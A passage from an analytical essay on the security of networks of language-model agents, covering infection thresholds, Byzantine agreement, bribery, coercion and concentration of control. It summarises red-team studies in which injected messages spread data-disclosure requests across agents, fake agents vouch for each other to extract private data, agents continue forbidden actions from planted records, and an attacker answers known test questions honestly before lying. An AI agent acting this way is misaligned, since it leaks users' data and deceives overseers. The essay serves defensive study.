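Halving the number of links would double the recovery time that the network can tolerate, but it would also lower the number of malicious agents that exact agreement can withstand from 49 to 24. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a network can have enough links for reliable votes but few enough to stop errors from spreading. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, and needs at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If an agent that makes an error causes an average of 0.04 further errors per link, each agent can have at most 24 links before errors keep spreading. At 0.08 the limit is 12, which is fewer than the vote needs, so no layout meets both requirements. The voting calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, so real agents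 would probably need more than 16 neighbours, and no number might be enough.

### Where the threshold misleads

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) concludes that, for a wide range of diseases, the network's layout affects the threshold only through λ₁. The threshold is also conservative. *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013) cites a proof that the mean-field equation never understates the true probability of infection, so if the equation predicts that an infection will die out, it will, provided the designer has the rates right.

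Above the threshold, the equation can overestimate the spread, especially on the ring. Adjacent agents on the ring share 98 of their 100 neighbours, so a newly infected agent soon wastes most of its attempts on agents already infected. In the random-looking graph, two linked agents share about one neighbour on average.

The eigenvalue is also a poor guide to how easily an outbreak can be stopped. *Multi-scale Local Network Structure Critically Impacts Epidemic Spread and Interventions* (2023) compared real networks with randomly rewired versions. The real networks had larger eigenvalues, but many epidemics on them were easier to disrupt. The paper compares the eigenvalue to a measure of how easily a material catches fire, which is different from how hard the fire is to put out.

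The model also assumes that one message can be enough to turn an agent. Suppose instead that an agent turns only after 25 neighbours have sent it the same message. On the ring, 25 malicious agents side by side can turn the agent next to them. That agent then helps turn the next one, and so on until every agent has turned. In the random-looking graph, 1,000 malicious agents scattered at random would turn hardly any others. Random links can therefore stop an attack that relies on many neighbours repeating a message, although they speed up one that needs only a single message.

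Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied persuasion by repetition. Their simulated agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words, each remembering its last five encounters. To simulate 10,000 agents with less computation, they copied the choices of four language models instead of running the models. They then measured how many stubborn agents it took to make a population abandon its usual word. When each agent had four links, a population based on the model Phi-4 abandoned its usual word once 12.8% of agents, placed at random, were stubborn. When all agents were linked, it took 28.8%. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in the same direction (12.2% and 16.6%), while Llama 3.1 showed the reverse (30.7% and 23.7%).

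For every model, the attack needed far fewer stubborn agents when they occupied the hubs. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share needed was 3% at the hubs, 16% when the agents were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. These percentages may not carry over to real attacks, because choosing between two words is much simpler than deciding whether to obey a suspicious instruction.

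### A race between the attack and the warning

The ring and the random-looking graph have the same threshold, but an infection spreads much faster through the random-looking graph. Suppose a message corrupts every agent it reaches, and each agent forwards it to all its neighbours at every step. On the ring, the message reaches 100 more agents per step, so it takes 100 steps to reach them all, compared with about three in the random-looking graph.

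Random links speed up a warning as much as an attack, but the warning starts later because somebody has to notice the attack first. Suppose a warning starts from a healthy agent one step after the attack and protects every agent it reaches before the attack does. In the random-looking graph, it protects fewer than 40 agents, and at most about 2,300 more receive both messages in the same step. On the ring, the warning and the attack meet between their starting points, so the warning protects almost half the network. Even if it starts 20 steps after the attack, it protects about 4,000 agents.

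The ring is also much easier to cut. Splitting it in half requires cutting about 2,550 links, compared with at least 200,000 in a Ramanujan graph. An infected stretch of the ring has the same 2,550 links to the outside whether it contains 1,000 agents or 5,000, whereas 1,000 infected agents in a Ramanujan graph have at least 72,000. An operator who controlled the whole network could cut 72,000 links with a single command. But if the agents belong to different owners, thousands of them would have to learn about the outbreak and act within a step or two.

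So expansion helps whichever message starts spreading first. It helps the warning if the attack has worked elsewhere but hasn't yet reached this network, and it helps the attack if the first sign of trouble is an infected agent.

### How easily do language-model agents infect each other?

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun a normal task, the researchers instructed one of them to do something that would destroy the laboratory. The attack succeeded only if this instruction, usually reworded, led an agent to run the dangerous procedure on the laboratory's robot. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from 2024.

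The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in two versions. One was an instruction to the agents to watch for attacks. The other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory, given to each agent, of having dealt safely with a different attack. In the active version of each defence, agents were also supposed to warn the others. The researchers measured cooperation by how often agents carried out harmless but unusual requests.

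| Defence | Laboratory survived | Agents followed harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions therefore improved safety but greatly reduced cooperation, while the false memories barely reduced cooperation on average. The results varied a lot between models. With instructions to be wary and warn others, one version of GPT-4o stopped every attack but followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 became less safe with the same instructions. Peigné and colleagues tested only simple attacks, and a false memory of one attack may not help against a more sophisticated one.

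In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), the test took place on a live internal platform. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks posting on a forum, sending private messages and trading. The researchers observed several ways in which an attack could use the connections between agents:

- *Propagation.* One message asked an agent to disclose private data and send the same request to another agent. It passed through all six agents in the test group, and each of them complied. It then kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 calls to language models, until the agents reached the limits on their actions.
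- *Amplification.* The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. When one agent objected, the others mostly voted its comment down.
- *Capture of the checking process.* Three fake agents contacted the same victim about an invented audit, and each named the other two as witnesses. Many victims checked with those witnesses and then gave away private information. Others refused because agreement among strangers proved nothing.

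Warnings spread on the platform too. A few agents posted about suspicious messages without being told to, and one wrote a popular statement about privacy. Other agents later repeated the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. However, the false accusation had also spread as a warning on the same forum. Microsoft Research describes individual cases and doesn't report how often each attack failed, so the test shows that these attacks are possible but not how common successful ones would be.

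An outbreak can start without a human attacker. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong at each decision, independently of the others, and 10,000 agents make 100 decisions each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will go wrong. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues tested whether other agents would then join in. They gave agents the record of an unfinished task in which a previous agent had been about to take a forbidden action, and told them to continue. Across four models and 20 scenarios, the agents took the forbidden action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% when they had an ordinary task. They were also more likely to take it when continuing the unfinished task than when somebody simply asked them to take it.

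If real messages were as persuasive as these records, an infected agent would need to reach only two or three others for the infection to grow. But Wu and colleagues generated the records with a modified model and placed them directly in each agent's history, which is probably more persuasive than a message from a stranger. They also didn't test whether the newly infected agents would infect others.

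Slow recovery may be an even bigger problem. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in groups of language-model agents and counted how many repeated it or relied on it. They fitted an infection model to the results and estimated that a claim had a 37–92% chance of passing along a link each round, while an agent had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it. At these rates, even two agents linked only to each other would be above the model's threshold for sustained spread. None of the agents was malicious, so an ordinary mistake could spread in the same way.

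### Slowing an attack without silencing the warning

A network could use different links for instructions and for alarms. In the running example, suppose instructions travel around the ring while alarms use the random-looking graph. If the agents detect an attack after ten steps and the alarm takes three more, the attack has reached at most about 1,300 agents. If instructions also used the random-looking graph, the attack would have reached every agent before the alarm began. However, honest instructions take up to 100 steps to cross the ring, and 100 well-placed malicious agents can still cut it in half.

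Alarms also need safeguards, or malicious agents will use them to shut down honest agents. A fixed format that only identifies a suspicious message would prevent the alarm from carrying new instructions, and a signature would show who sent it. Agents could wait for alarms from 25 neighbours before acting. This would stop nearly all false alarms from 1,000 malicious agents scattered at random, but in the random-looking graph it would also stop a true alarm that only a few agents had raised.

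Compartments limit how far an infection can go, but they change the threshold little. *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013) considers two networks joined by links that carry an infection at α times the normal rate. Suppose each half of the running example has 5,000 agents, and each agent has 90 links inside its half and 10 to the other half. The largest eigenvalue is then 90 + 10α. Completely blocking the links between the halves lowers it only from 100 to 90, so most infections that would have persisted in the whole network will still persist in one half. The other 5,000 agents are safe, but they can't check the infected half's work or warn it.

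Compartments work only if they are really separate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 systems for testing AI agents and found that some had connections their designers may not have intended. For instance, one popular coding tool put its test environments on the same default network, so one environment could read a file from another. Turning off the receiving environment's network access blocked this. Agents may also share memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* suggests that dividing this memory and restricting each agent's privileges may protect a system for longer than filtering its messages.

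Rate limits can remove the disadvantage of having many links. If each agent may send only a fixed number of messages per day, doubling its links halves the traffic on each. Niu and colleagues prove that in their model the threshold is then the same for every layout, as long as all agents are equally easy to infect. The final size of an outbreak can still depend on the layout. A limit low enough to stop an infection may also slow honest work too much, and it will delay warnings unless they are exempt.

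Limiting how quickly agents can receive infections is less reliable. *The Behavior of Epidemics under Bounded Susceptibility* (2015) shows that if a large enough part of the network is randomly connected, an infection can still last for a time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Limiting how many times agents may forward a message also does little in a network with short paths. With a limit of two steps, a message can reach about 200 agents on the ring, but about 6,300 in the random-looking graph. Agents may also evade the limit by accident when they reword a request. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an agent turned an attacker's request into its own questionnaire, with no trace of where the request had come from.

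Faster recovery has the same effect on the threshold as removing links, but keeps the honest agents' connections intact. In the earlier example, an infection dies out if agents recover in less than ten hours on average. The operator could achieve this without knowing which agents are infected, by resetting every agent at random times, on average slightly more than once every ten hours. With 10,000 agents, that means over 1,000 resets per hour, each of which may destroy useful work. A tracing system could make recovery more selective. Xie and colleagues built one that follows claims from message to message and intervenes when they look wrong. It prevented the planted error from surviving to the end in at least 89% of runs.

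It would be better still if agents couldn't catch the same infection twice, for example because the operator had fixed the weakness the attack exploited. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, proves that in this case, if δ/β is greater than λ₁ and few agents are infected at the start, only a few will ever be infected. A reset alone doesn't make an agent immune. If the malicious instruction is still in a shared memory, the agent may read it again as soon as it restarts.

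## What if honest agents are taken over, bribed or coerced later?

A malicious message spreads along the network's links, but an attacker can also watch the network run and then target the agents that matter most. An *adaptive* attacker, who picks victims while the network runs, is therefore more dangerous than a *static* one, who must pick them beforehand. A *mobile* attacker can also release some agents and take over others.

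Limits that follow from the layout alone hold against all of these attackers. For example, in the Ramanujan graph, at most 247 honest agents can have half their neighbours malicious at any moment, although a mobile attacker can choose different victims later. Protocols that rely on the attacker not knowing something in advance are much more fragile.

### Why a small committee is a good target

Suppose all 10,000 agents can message each other directly. A round in which every agent messages every other agent takes about 100 million messages. The network can avoid most of these by drawing a committee of 100 agents at random. The committee runs an ordinary agreement protocol, and each member sends the result to all the other agents, who adopt the version that a majority of members sent. Each round inside the committee takes 9,900 messages, and announcing the result takes about a million.

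*Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) explains why this works against a static attacker but not an adaptive one. If the 1,000 malicious agents are fixed before the draw, the committee includes about ten of them on average. The chance that it includes 34 or more, enough to break the guarantee, is less than one in 10 billion. An adaptive attacker waits for the draw and then corrupts 34 members. If it corrupts 51, about a twentieth of the static attacker's 1,000, it has a majority of the committee and can dictate the result to everyone else.

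One solution is to keep the committee secret until it acts. Each agent holds a secret key and uses it to compute a number that looks random to everyone else. If the number is low enough, the agent is on the committee for that round, and it sends proof of this with its vote. The attacker learns who the members are only after they have sent their votes, and the next round has a new committee.

The attacker could still seize a member just after it votes "yes" and use its proof of membership to vote "no" as well. Some earlier protocols prevented this by having members erase their signing secrets after voting, before the attacker arrived. Erasure may be hard to guarantee for AI agents whose operators keep logs and backups. Abraham and colleagues avoid the need for it by holding a separate draw for each possible vote. An agent drawn to vote "yes" is then no more likely than any other to be entitled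 to vote "no", so the attacker gains nothing by singling it out.

King and Saia's *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier* (2010) offers another solution. In their earlier protocol, agents competed in a tournament to join a small final committee, so an adaptive attacker could wait and corrupt the winners. In the new one, agents enter random numbers instead of themselves. Each agent splits its numbers into shares and distributes them among a group of others, and nobody can reconstruct a number from fewer than about half of its shares. When a number wins, the agents holding its shares split them again among a larger group and erase their own copies. The further a number advances, the more agents an attacker has to corrupt to learn it early or destroy it. The protocol tolerates corruption of just under a third of the agents, and the data each agent sends grows roughly with the square root of the number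 of agents. However, every pair of agents needs a private channel.

A committee can even be public if its job is small and brief. In *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025), all the agents vote, and those that see no clear majority use a shared coin toss. Committees fixed in advance by the agents' identity numbers take turns supplying the toss. To interfere with every toss, the attacker would have to corrupt some members of every committee, and it can't corrupt enough agents to do that. A mobile attacker might be able to, because it could release each committee's members after their turn and corrupt members of the next.

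None of the small secret committees is safe from an attacker who can also delete messages after reading them, for instance by controlling the routers that carry the agents' messages. This attacker can take over each of the 100 members as it votes and delete the vote, so 100 corruptions silence the whole committee. Abraham and colleagues prove that any protocol that resists this attacker, even a randomised one, needs a number of messages that grows like *f*², where *f* is the number of corrupt agents. A company that hosts many AI agents on its servers may have this power over their messages.

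### Restoring agents faster than an attacker takes them

A mobile attacker, which moves from machine to machine, can eventually take over every agent in the network. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced this attacker and showed that a network can still compute correctly if only a limited fraction of its machines is infected at once. When the attacker leaves a machine, the machine restarts, erases its memory and loads clean software from read-only storage. It also draws new random numbers, because the attacker has seen the old ones and could use them to predict the machine's choices.

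Restarting is not enough to protect a secret that the machines hold jointly. Suppose the 10,000 agents have split a signing key into 10,000 shares, any 3,334 of which reveal it. An attacker who holds 1,000 agents at a time will have collected 4,000 shares after occupying four different groups. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore have the machines replace their shares regularly. The machines jointly create random shares of the number zero, and each adds its share of zero to its old key share. The key stays the same, but an attacker can't combine shares stolen before a replacement with shares stolen after it. This works only if every honest machine erases its old share.

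All this requires the machines to exchange more messages, but Ostrovsky and Yung say these messages have a special form that can't carry a virus. Language-model agents that arranged their recovery in ordinary prose would lose this protection.

Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a working system built on a similar principle. The system restores every machine on a schedule, even if no one suspects it, because a corrupt machine may behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of them. A timer regularly hands control to a small program in read-only memory, and a separate chip holds the machine's private key and signs messages without revealing it. An attacker without physical access can't stop the timer or copy the key. The machines also replace the keys they use for everyday messages, so an attacker can't keep impersonating a machine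 after it recovers.

The system works as long as fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within a *window of vulnerability*. This window lasts twice the time between key changes, plus the longest time from a machine's corruption to its recovery. In Castro and Liskov's tests, the window could be as short as 2 to 10 minutes with little effect on the service.

In the running example, suppose every agent is linked to every other, so the network tolerates 3,333 corrupt agents, and an attacker takes over 50 a day. The attacker would control 3,300 agents after 66 days and 3,350 after 67, so the operator must restore every agent within 66 days, or about 152 agents a day. If the agents change their message keys daily, the limit is 64 days by Castro and Liskov's formula. In a sparse network with 100 links per agent and no signatures, exact agreement tolerates only 49 corrupt agents, so the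 operator would have to restore all 10,000 in less than a day.

The clean copy must come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise each restoration installs the attacker's version, and at 152 restorations a day the network passes its limit in about 22 days, even without further break-ins. For an AI agent, the clean copy includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Memory is the hardest of these to restore. In Castro and Liskov's system, all the machines hold the same data, so a restored machine can check what it receives against the others. Agents that have worked on different tasks don't have duplicate memories, so restoring one may mean discarding what it has learned.

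The rate of 50 a day is also an assumption. An attacker who finds a weakness that all the agents share may take over thousands in an hour. Castro and Liskov warn that their method helps little if the machines tend to fail together, and recommend running them in different places, under different administrators and with different software.

### Agents with a reason to defect

Recovery also doesn't help when an agent works as its owner intends and the owner profits from breaking the rules. The person or company that instructs an AI agent usually has a use for money, even if the agent doesn't.

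Treating every self-interested agent as Byzantine would make the usual guarantees worthless, since all the owners may be self-interested. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore divides agents into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. An altruistic agent follows the procedure even when it would gain by deviating, while a rational agent deviates only if it gains. Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which people's computers back up each other's files, and everybody is tempted to use the others' storage without providing any. Their guarantee holds if at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* agents are Byzantine, which is 3,332 out of 10,000, even if all the rest are rational.

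To achieve this, the protocol has to make following the rules the choice that benefits an agent most. This is easy when cheating leaves evidence. If an agent signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it broke its promise. Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider can't tell whether an agent failed to answer or its accuser is lying. Aiyer and colleagues let agents refuse to serve those who don't answer them and demand extra work from those who answer late. They also make the convenient message take as many resources to send as the correct one, so that agents gain nothing by choosing it.

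They assume that rational agents don't collude, and count any that do as Byzantine. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows for coalitions. It calls a set of strategies *k-resilient* if no member of any coalition of up to *k* agents can gain when the coalition deviates. The definition covers every member because a single agent might hijack, threaten or pay the others. A set of strategies is *t-immune* if up to *t* agents can do anything without making the others worse off.

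*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011) gives a simple example of how each property can fail. In the first game, each player gets 1 if everybody chooses 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the others get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. When everybody chooses 0, no player can gain by switching alone, but any two can gain by switching together, so everybody choosing 0 isn't 2-resilient. In the second game, each player gets 2 if everyone stays to bargain. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a single player who leaves for no good reason leaves everyone else with nothing, so everyone staying isn't even 1-immune.

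A *(k, t)-robust* arrangement resists a coalition of *k* rational agents even when *t* others behave arbitrarily. If agents could reach such an arrangement with the help of a mediator they all trusted, the 2006 paper guarantees that, under certain conditions, they can also reach it just by exchanging messages. The table shows these conditions and how large the coalition can be if 1,000 of the 10,000 agents are malicious.

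| What the agents have | Condition | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels between all pairs | 3(k + t) < n | 2,333 |
| Private channels and a way to punish deviation | 3t + 2k < n | 3,499 |
| Cryptography | 2(k + t) < n | 3,999 |
| Cryptography and a way to punish deviation | 2t + k < n | 7,999 |

With cryptography, the guarantee is approximate because a coalition may still gain a very small amount. Punishment makes a large difference because a coalition has less reason to deviate if the others can leave it worse off than before.

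These results ignore the cost of sending messages. Suppose each message costs money and a protocol starts with agent A contacting agent B. If B never answers, A would have saved money by not contacting it. The 2011 article shows that no protocol that requires communication can then be (1, 1)-robust, however many agents there are, because robustness requires that A never gains by deviating, whatever B does. This affects language-model agents in particular, since each message they write or read uses computing power. Aiyer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rational agents prepare for the worst from the Byzantine ones. This is reasonable for cautious owners, but an owner who knows which agents are faulty may still profit from deviating.

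### A bribe that costs nothing

Some networks try to encourage honest voting by rewarding agents that vote with the majority. Their designers hope each agent will tell the truth because it expects the others to. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how an attacker can exploit such a scheme. Buterin credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

Suppose the reward, P, is $10. The attacker promises $11 to every agent that votes for a certain lie, but only if the lie loses. The extra dollar is the epsilon in the attack's name.

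| How most others vote | Payoff for voting for the truth | Payoff for the lie, without the bribe | Payoff for the lie, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the truth | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| For the lie | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Whatever an agent expects the others to do, it now earns more by voting for the lie. If all the agents reason like this, the lie wins, the network pays them $10 each, and the attacker pays nothing. For this to work, the agents only have to believe that the attacker would pay if the lie lost. With 10,000 voters, at most 4,999 could vote for the lie and still lose, so the attacker needs to show that it has about $55,000.

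The network can make the attack harder by requiring a deposit, which agents in the minority lose when the vote is close. The promised bribe must then exceed the deposit. With deposits of $1,000, the attacker would have to show that it has about $5 million, but it would still pay nothing if it won. Buterin also considers having the agents split their votes, 51% for the truth and 49% for the lie, so that the truth wins and the group still collects the bribe. This fails because each agent would earn more by always voting for the lie.

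The bribe is free only because the network rewards agreement. If a reliable outside check decided who got the reward, an agent that voted for the lie would lose its $10 even if the lie won, and the attacker would have to pay for every vote. The attack fails if more than half of the agents vote honestly regardless of bribes. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's proof of work has the same weakness in theory but has survived in practice, perhaps because attackers can't be sure that everyone will take the money. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a forum post responding to his article, suggests that even the unmodified scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery.

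Other bribes do cost the attacker money when they work. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes *guided* bribes, which reward an agent for following instructions, from *effective* bribes, which the attacker pays only if the attack succeeds. Either kind may be cheap in a large network. Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, points out that a small participant's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and that most of the harm falls on others. Suppose a bad decision would cost the owner of each of 10,000 agents $1,000, and one agent's vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Selling that vote costs its owner only $1 on average. An attacker that already controls 1,000 of the agents could buy the other 4,001 votes it needs for a majority at $2 each, and so cause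 $10 million of harm for about $8,000.

An attacker can also pay honest agents to leave. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implements such a bribe for Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators vote on its contents. It calculates that the best offer would be about $34,000 per validator. In the running example, 7,000 honest agents would have to leave before the 1,000 malicious ones made up a third of a fully linked network, but only 2,334 would have to change sides. However, leaving usually breaks no rule, so the network can't punish agents for it.

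### Threats

If a threat works, the attacker doesn't have to carry it out, just as an attacker offering the P + epsilon bribe doesn't have to pay if the bribe works. The victim may be an agent or its owner. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, described how attackers could use cryptography for extortion, by cutting victims off from their own data or by leaking it. An attacker could use the same methods to demand a vote instead of a ransom.

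A coerced agent is harder to find than one that an attacker has broken into. It has an honest record, so a trust score like DynaTrust's would rate it highly. An audit of its model and memory might find nothing wrong, and restoring it from a clean copy wouldn't remove the attacker's threat. It may be unable to ask for help if the attacker reads its messages or has threatened to punish it for reporting. The other agents can identify it only by what it does next, and even a suspicious vote may be an honest mistake. A fault bound therefore has to count every agent that an attacker could coerce at the same time.

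A secret ballot helps against both threats and bribes, because the attacker can't tell whether an agent obeyed. The agent must also be unable to prove how it voted, or the attacker will demand the proof. An AI agent's logs can reveal its vote, so they must be hidden from the attacker too, which is impossible if the attacker is threatening an owner who can read everything. The attacker can still offer to reward every agent if the lie wins, since the result is public. But a single vote hardly affects the result. That makes public votes cheap to buy, but it also means that an agent voting in secret can vote honestly and still hope to be paid.

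However, secret ballots conflict with defences that rely on knowing who said what, such as using an agent's votes to judge whether it is corrupt. A network could keep the final vote secret but require agents to sign the evidence and arguments that come before it. Alternatively, it could use a secret committee. Its members could sign their votes, and the attacker still wouldn't know in advance whom to threaten.

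Penalties work better against bribes than against threats. If an agent would lose a $1,000 deposit for proven misconduct, a bribe has to be worth more than that. But an attacker who can destroy the owner's business can make obeying the smaller loss at almost any penalty, and the penalty then falls on the victim. It is safer to require support from agents that no single attacker can threaten, which means checking who has power over them.

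### Counting controllers instead of agents

A developer can change thousands of agents with one update. A hosting company can read their memory, copy keys that aren't in protected hardware, and delete their messages. A state may be able to order both companies to act and forbid them to tell anyone. When one of these controllers cares about a decision, all the agents under its control are effectively one member. OpenAI controlled all 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so no voting rule among them could have protected the result from the company.

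The one-third limit then applies to controllers. Suppose 10,000 agents are divided equally among ten developers, four hosting companies and two states.

| Who might misuse control | Number of controllers | Number the network can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 3 |
| Hosting companies | 4 | 1 |
| States | 2 | 0 |

The network can resist three dishonest developers, but one hostile state can break the guarantee. Adding more developers wouldn't help, because they would still be in the same two countries. If the shares are unequal, the largest controller poses the greatest risk. For example, a developer with 4,000 of the agents exceeds the limit of 3,333 by itself. Proactive recovery doesn't protect against a controller that supplies the clean copies.

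A designer can spread the agents over more jurisdictions and require approval in most of them. For example, a network with seven jurisdictions of about 1,429 agents each could approve a proposal only if a majority of the agents in at least five jurisdictions supported it. Two hostile states could neither pass a proposal that the other five rejected nor block one that the other five supported. An attacker with 1,000 agents could take an outright majority in only one jurisdiction, since that requires 715 agents. The network could therefore withstand this attacker and one hostile state together if the remaining honest agents agreed. This calculation fails if states act together, or if one state can compel a company to change agents it runs abroad.

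Dividing control also makes it harder to stop the agents when they go wrong. A developer that controls all 10,000 agents can shut them down with one command, whereas seven jurisdictions might need days to agree. The designer could let any one jurisdiction pause the network, but a single hostile jurisdiction could then keep it from deciding anything.

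## What have experiments with networks of language models found?

In most of the theorems discussed so far, extra links help agents tolerate liars. For example, exact agreement despite *f* liars requires a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1. Some experiments with language models seem to contradict this, because well-connected groups did worse than sparse ones when one member lied.

### One liar among six agents

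*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of six agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. One agent in each group had instructions to give wrong answers and argue for them. The agents first answered alone. In each of the next ten rounds, they read their neighbours' answers and reasons, then answered again. The questions were 153 factual statements to mark true or false, 127 commonsense questions and 113 school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the five honest agents were right before and after the discussion.

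| Layout | Links | Agents linked to the attacker | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Wheel | 10 | 5 | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
| All linked | 15 | 5 | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

(Yu and colleagues call the fourth layout a star, but the statistics they give for it match a wheel, which is a star whose outer agents also form a ring. The same statistics put the attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the wheel.)

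Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but the table supports this only weakly. The fully linked group did best on mathematics, and did better on facts than every layout except the chain. The attacker's position seems to matter more. The attacker could speak to only one agent when it was at the end of the chain. It could speak to all five in both the wheel and the fully linked group, but each honest agent heard from four other honest agents in the fully linked group and only two in the wheel.

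Dolev's theorem implies a very different ranking of these layouts. With one malicious agent, exact agreement requires a connectivity of at least three, so it is possible in the wheel and the fully linked group but not in the chain, the ring or the tree. The chain's good result is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst position an attacker could take. An attacker in the middle of the chain would control everything that passed between the two ends.

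The wheel is harder to explain, since its agents had enough links and still did worst. If each outer agent had chosen the most common answer among those it could see (its own, those of its two neighbours on the rim, and the hub's) and kept its own in a tie, the honest agents would have stayed right on facts about 95% of the time, whether they made their mistakes independently or all together. Instead, they fell to 67%. The same rule would have kept the fully linked group at 94% or better, rather than 80%. In both networks, the liar persuaded agents who had enough correct answers in view to outvote it.

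The lying agent also didn't stick to its wrong answers. In the three layouts for which Yu and colleagues report its answers to factual questions, its accuracy rose by about 36 points in the second round and then settled near 50%, so the honest agents had partly persuaded it too. A Byzantine agent that kept giving wrong answers might have done more damage.

### How much does an agent give way?

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, measure how far language models give way to each other. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In this model, each agent eventually settles on

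final belief = (1 − ψ) × original belief + ψ × average belief of its neighbours

where ψ is a number from 0 to 1. An agent with ψ = 0 ignores everybody. If ψ is 1 for all the honest agents, they are plain averagers, and one stubborn agent eventually wins them all over, as in the temperature example. For values in between, the honest agents stop somewhere between their original beliefs and the attacker's.

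The model predicts that an attacker's influence depends heavily on its position. In an example with six agents, one is an attacker that never changes its belief, and the other five have a ψ of one half and give all their neighbours equal weight. The attacker determines 58% of the group's final average belief from the hub of a star, 31% in a fully linked group and 23% from an outer position in the star. With 10,000 agents, it still determines 50% from the hub, but only about 0.02% in the fully linked group.

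Abedini and colleagues tested this with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and MiniMax-M2.5. The agents discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool, for ten rounds each. The attacker had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers took the questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker, and counted how often an honest agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the fully linked group and 24% with the attacker in an outer position. The order is the one the model predicts. (The numbers are also close to those in the example above, but that is partly luck, since one half was an arbitrary choice and the experiment counted changed answers instead of average beliefs.)

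The model also described individual discussions fairly well. After the researchers fitted it to a discussion up to the seventh round, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in beliefs over the last three rounds, depending on the language model and the questions.

This may explain why extra links help in theory but not always in experiments. If an agent averages what its neighbours say, only the proportion of malicious neighbours matters, so ten out of 100 influence it as much as one out of ten. But an agent that takes a majority vote benefits from more neighbours, because a large sample is less likely to have a malicious majority. If a tenth of all agents are malicious and scattered at random, the chance that at least half of an agent's neighbours are malicious is about 1 in 600 with ten links, and less than 1 in 10²³ with 100.

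Suppose every honest agent in the running example starts out believing the truth and has 100 neighbours, 10 of them malicious. When ψ is 0.5, the honest agents end up 9% of the way from the truth to the lie. When ψ is 0.9, they end up 47% of the way, and above about 0.91 they end up closer to the lie than to the truth. The results are the same for the ring lattice and the random-looking graph, so in this model neither expansion nor the number of links protects against scattered attackers. A designer would have to make the agents less ready to give way or teach them which neighbours to ignore.

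Abedini and colleagues tested two defences. The first, instructing the honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive, generally made them safer but had little effect on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model. Stubborn agents also find it harder to reach agreement when nobody is lying. In the second, the system's owner asked ten test questions with known answers, then told every agent how much to trust each of the others. With agents based on GPT-OSS-120B, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 9% to 2%. But an attacker that knew which questions were tests could answer those correctly and lie afterwards. Its success rate then rose to 95%, because the other agents had instructions to follow whoever had the best record. When the owner kept checking a random fifth of the later questions, the rate fell to 15%, still higher than the 9% with no defence.

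### Links for checking

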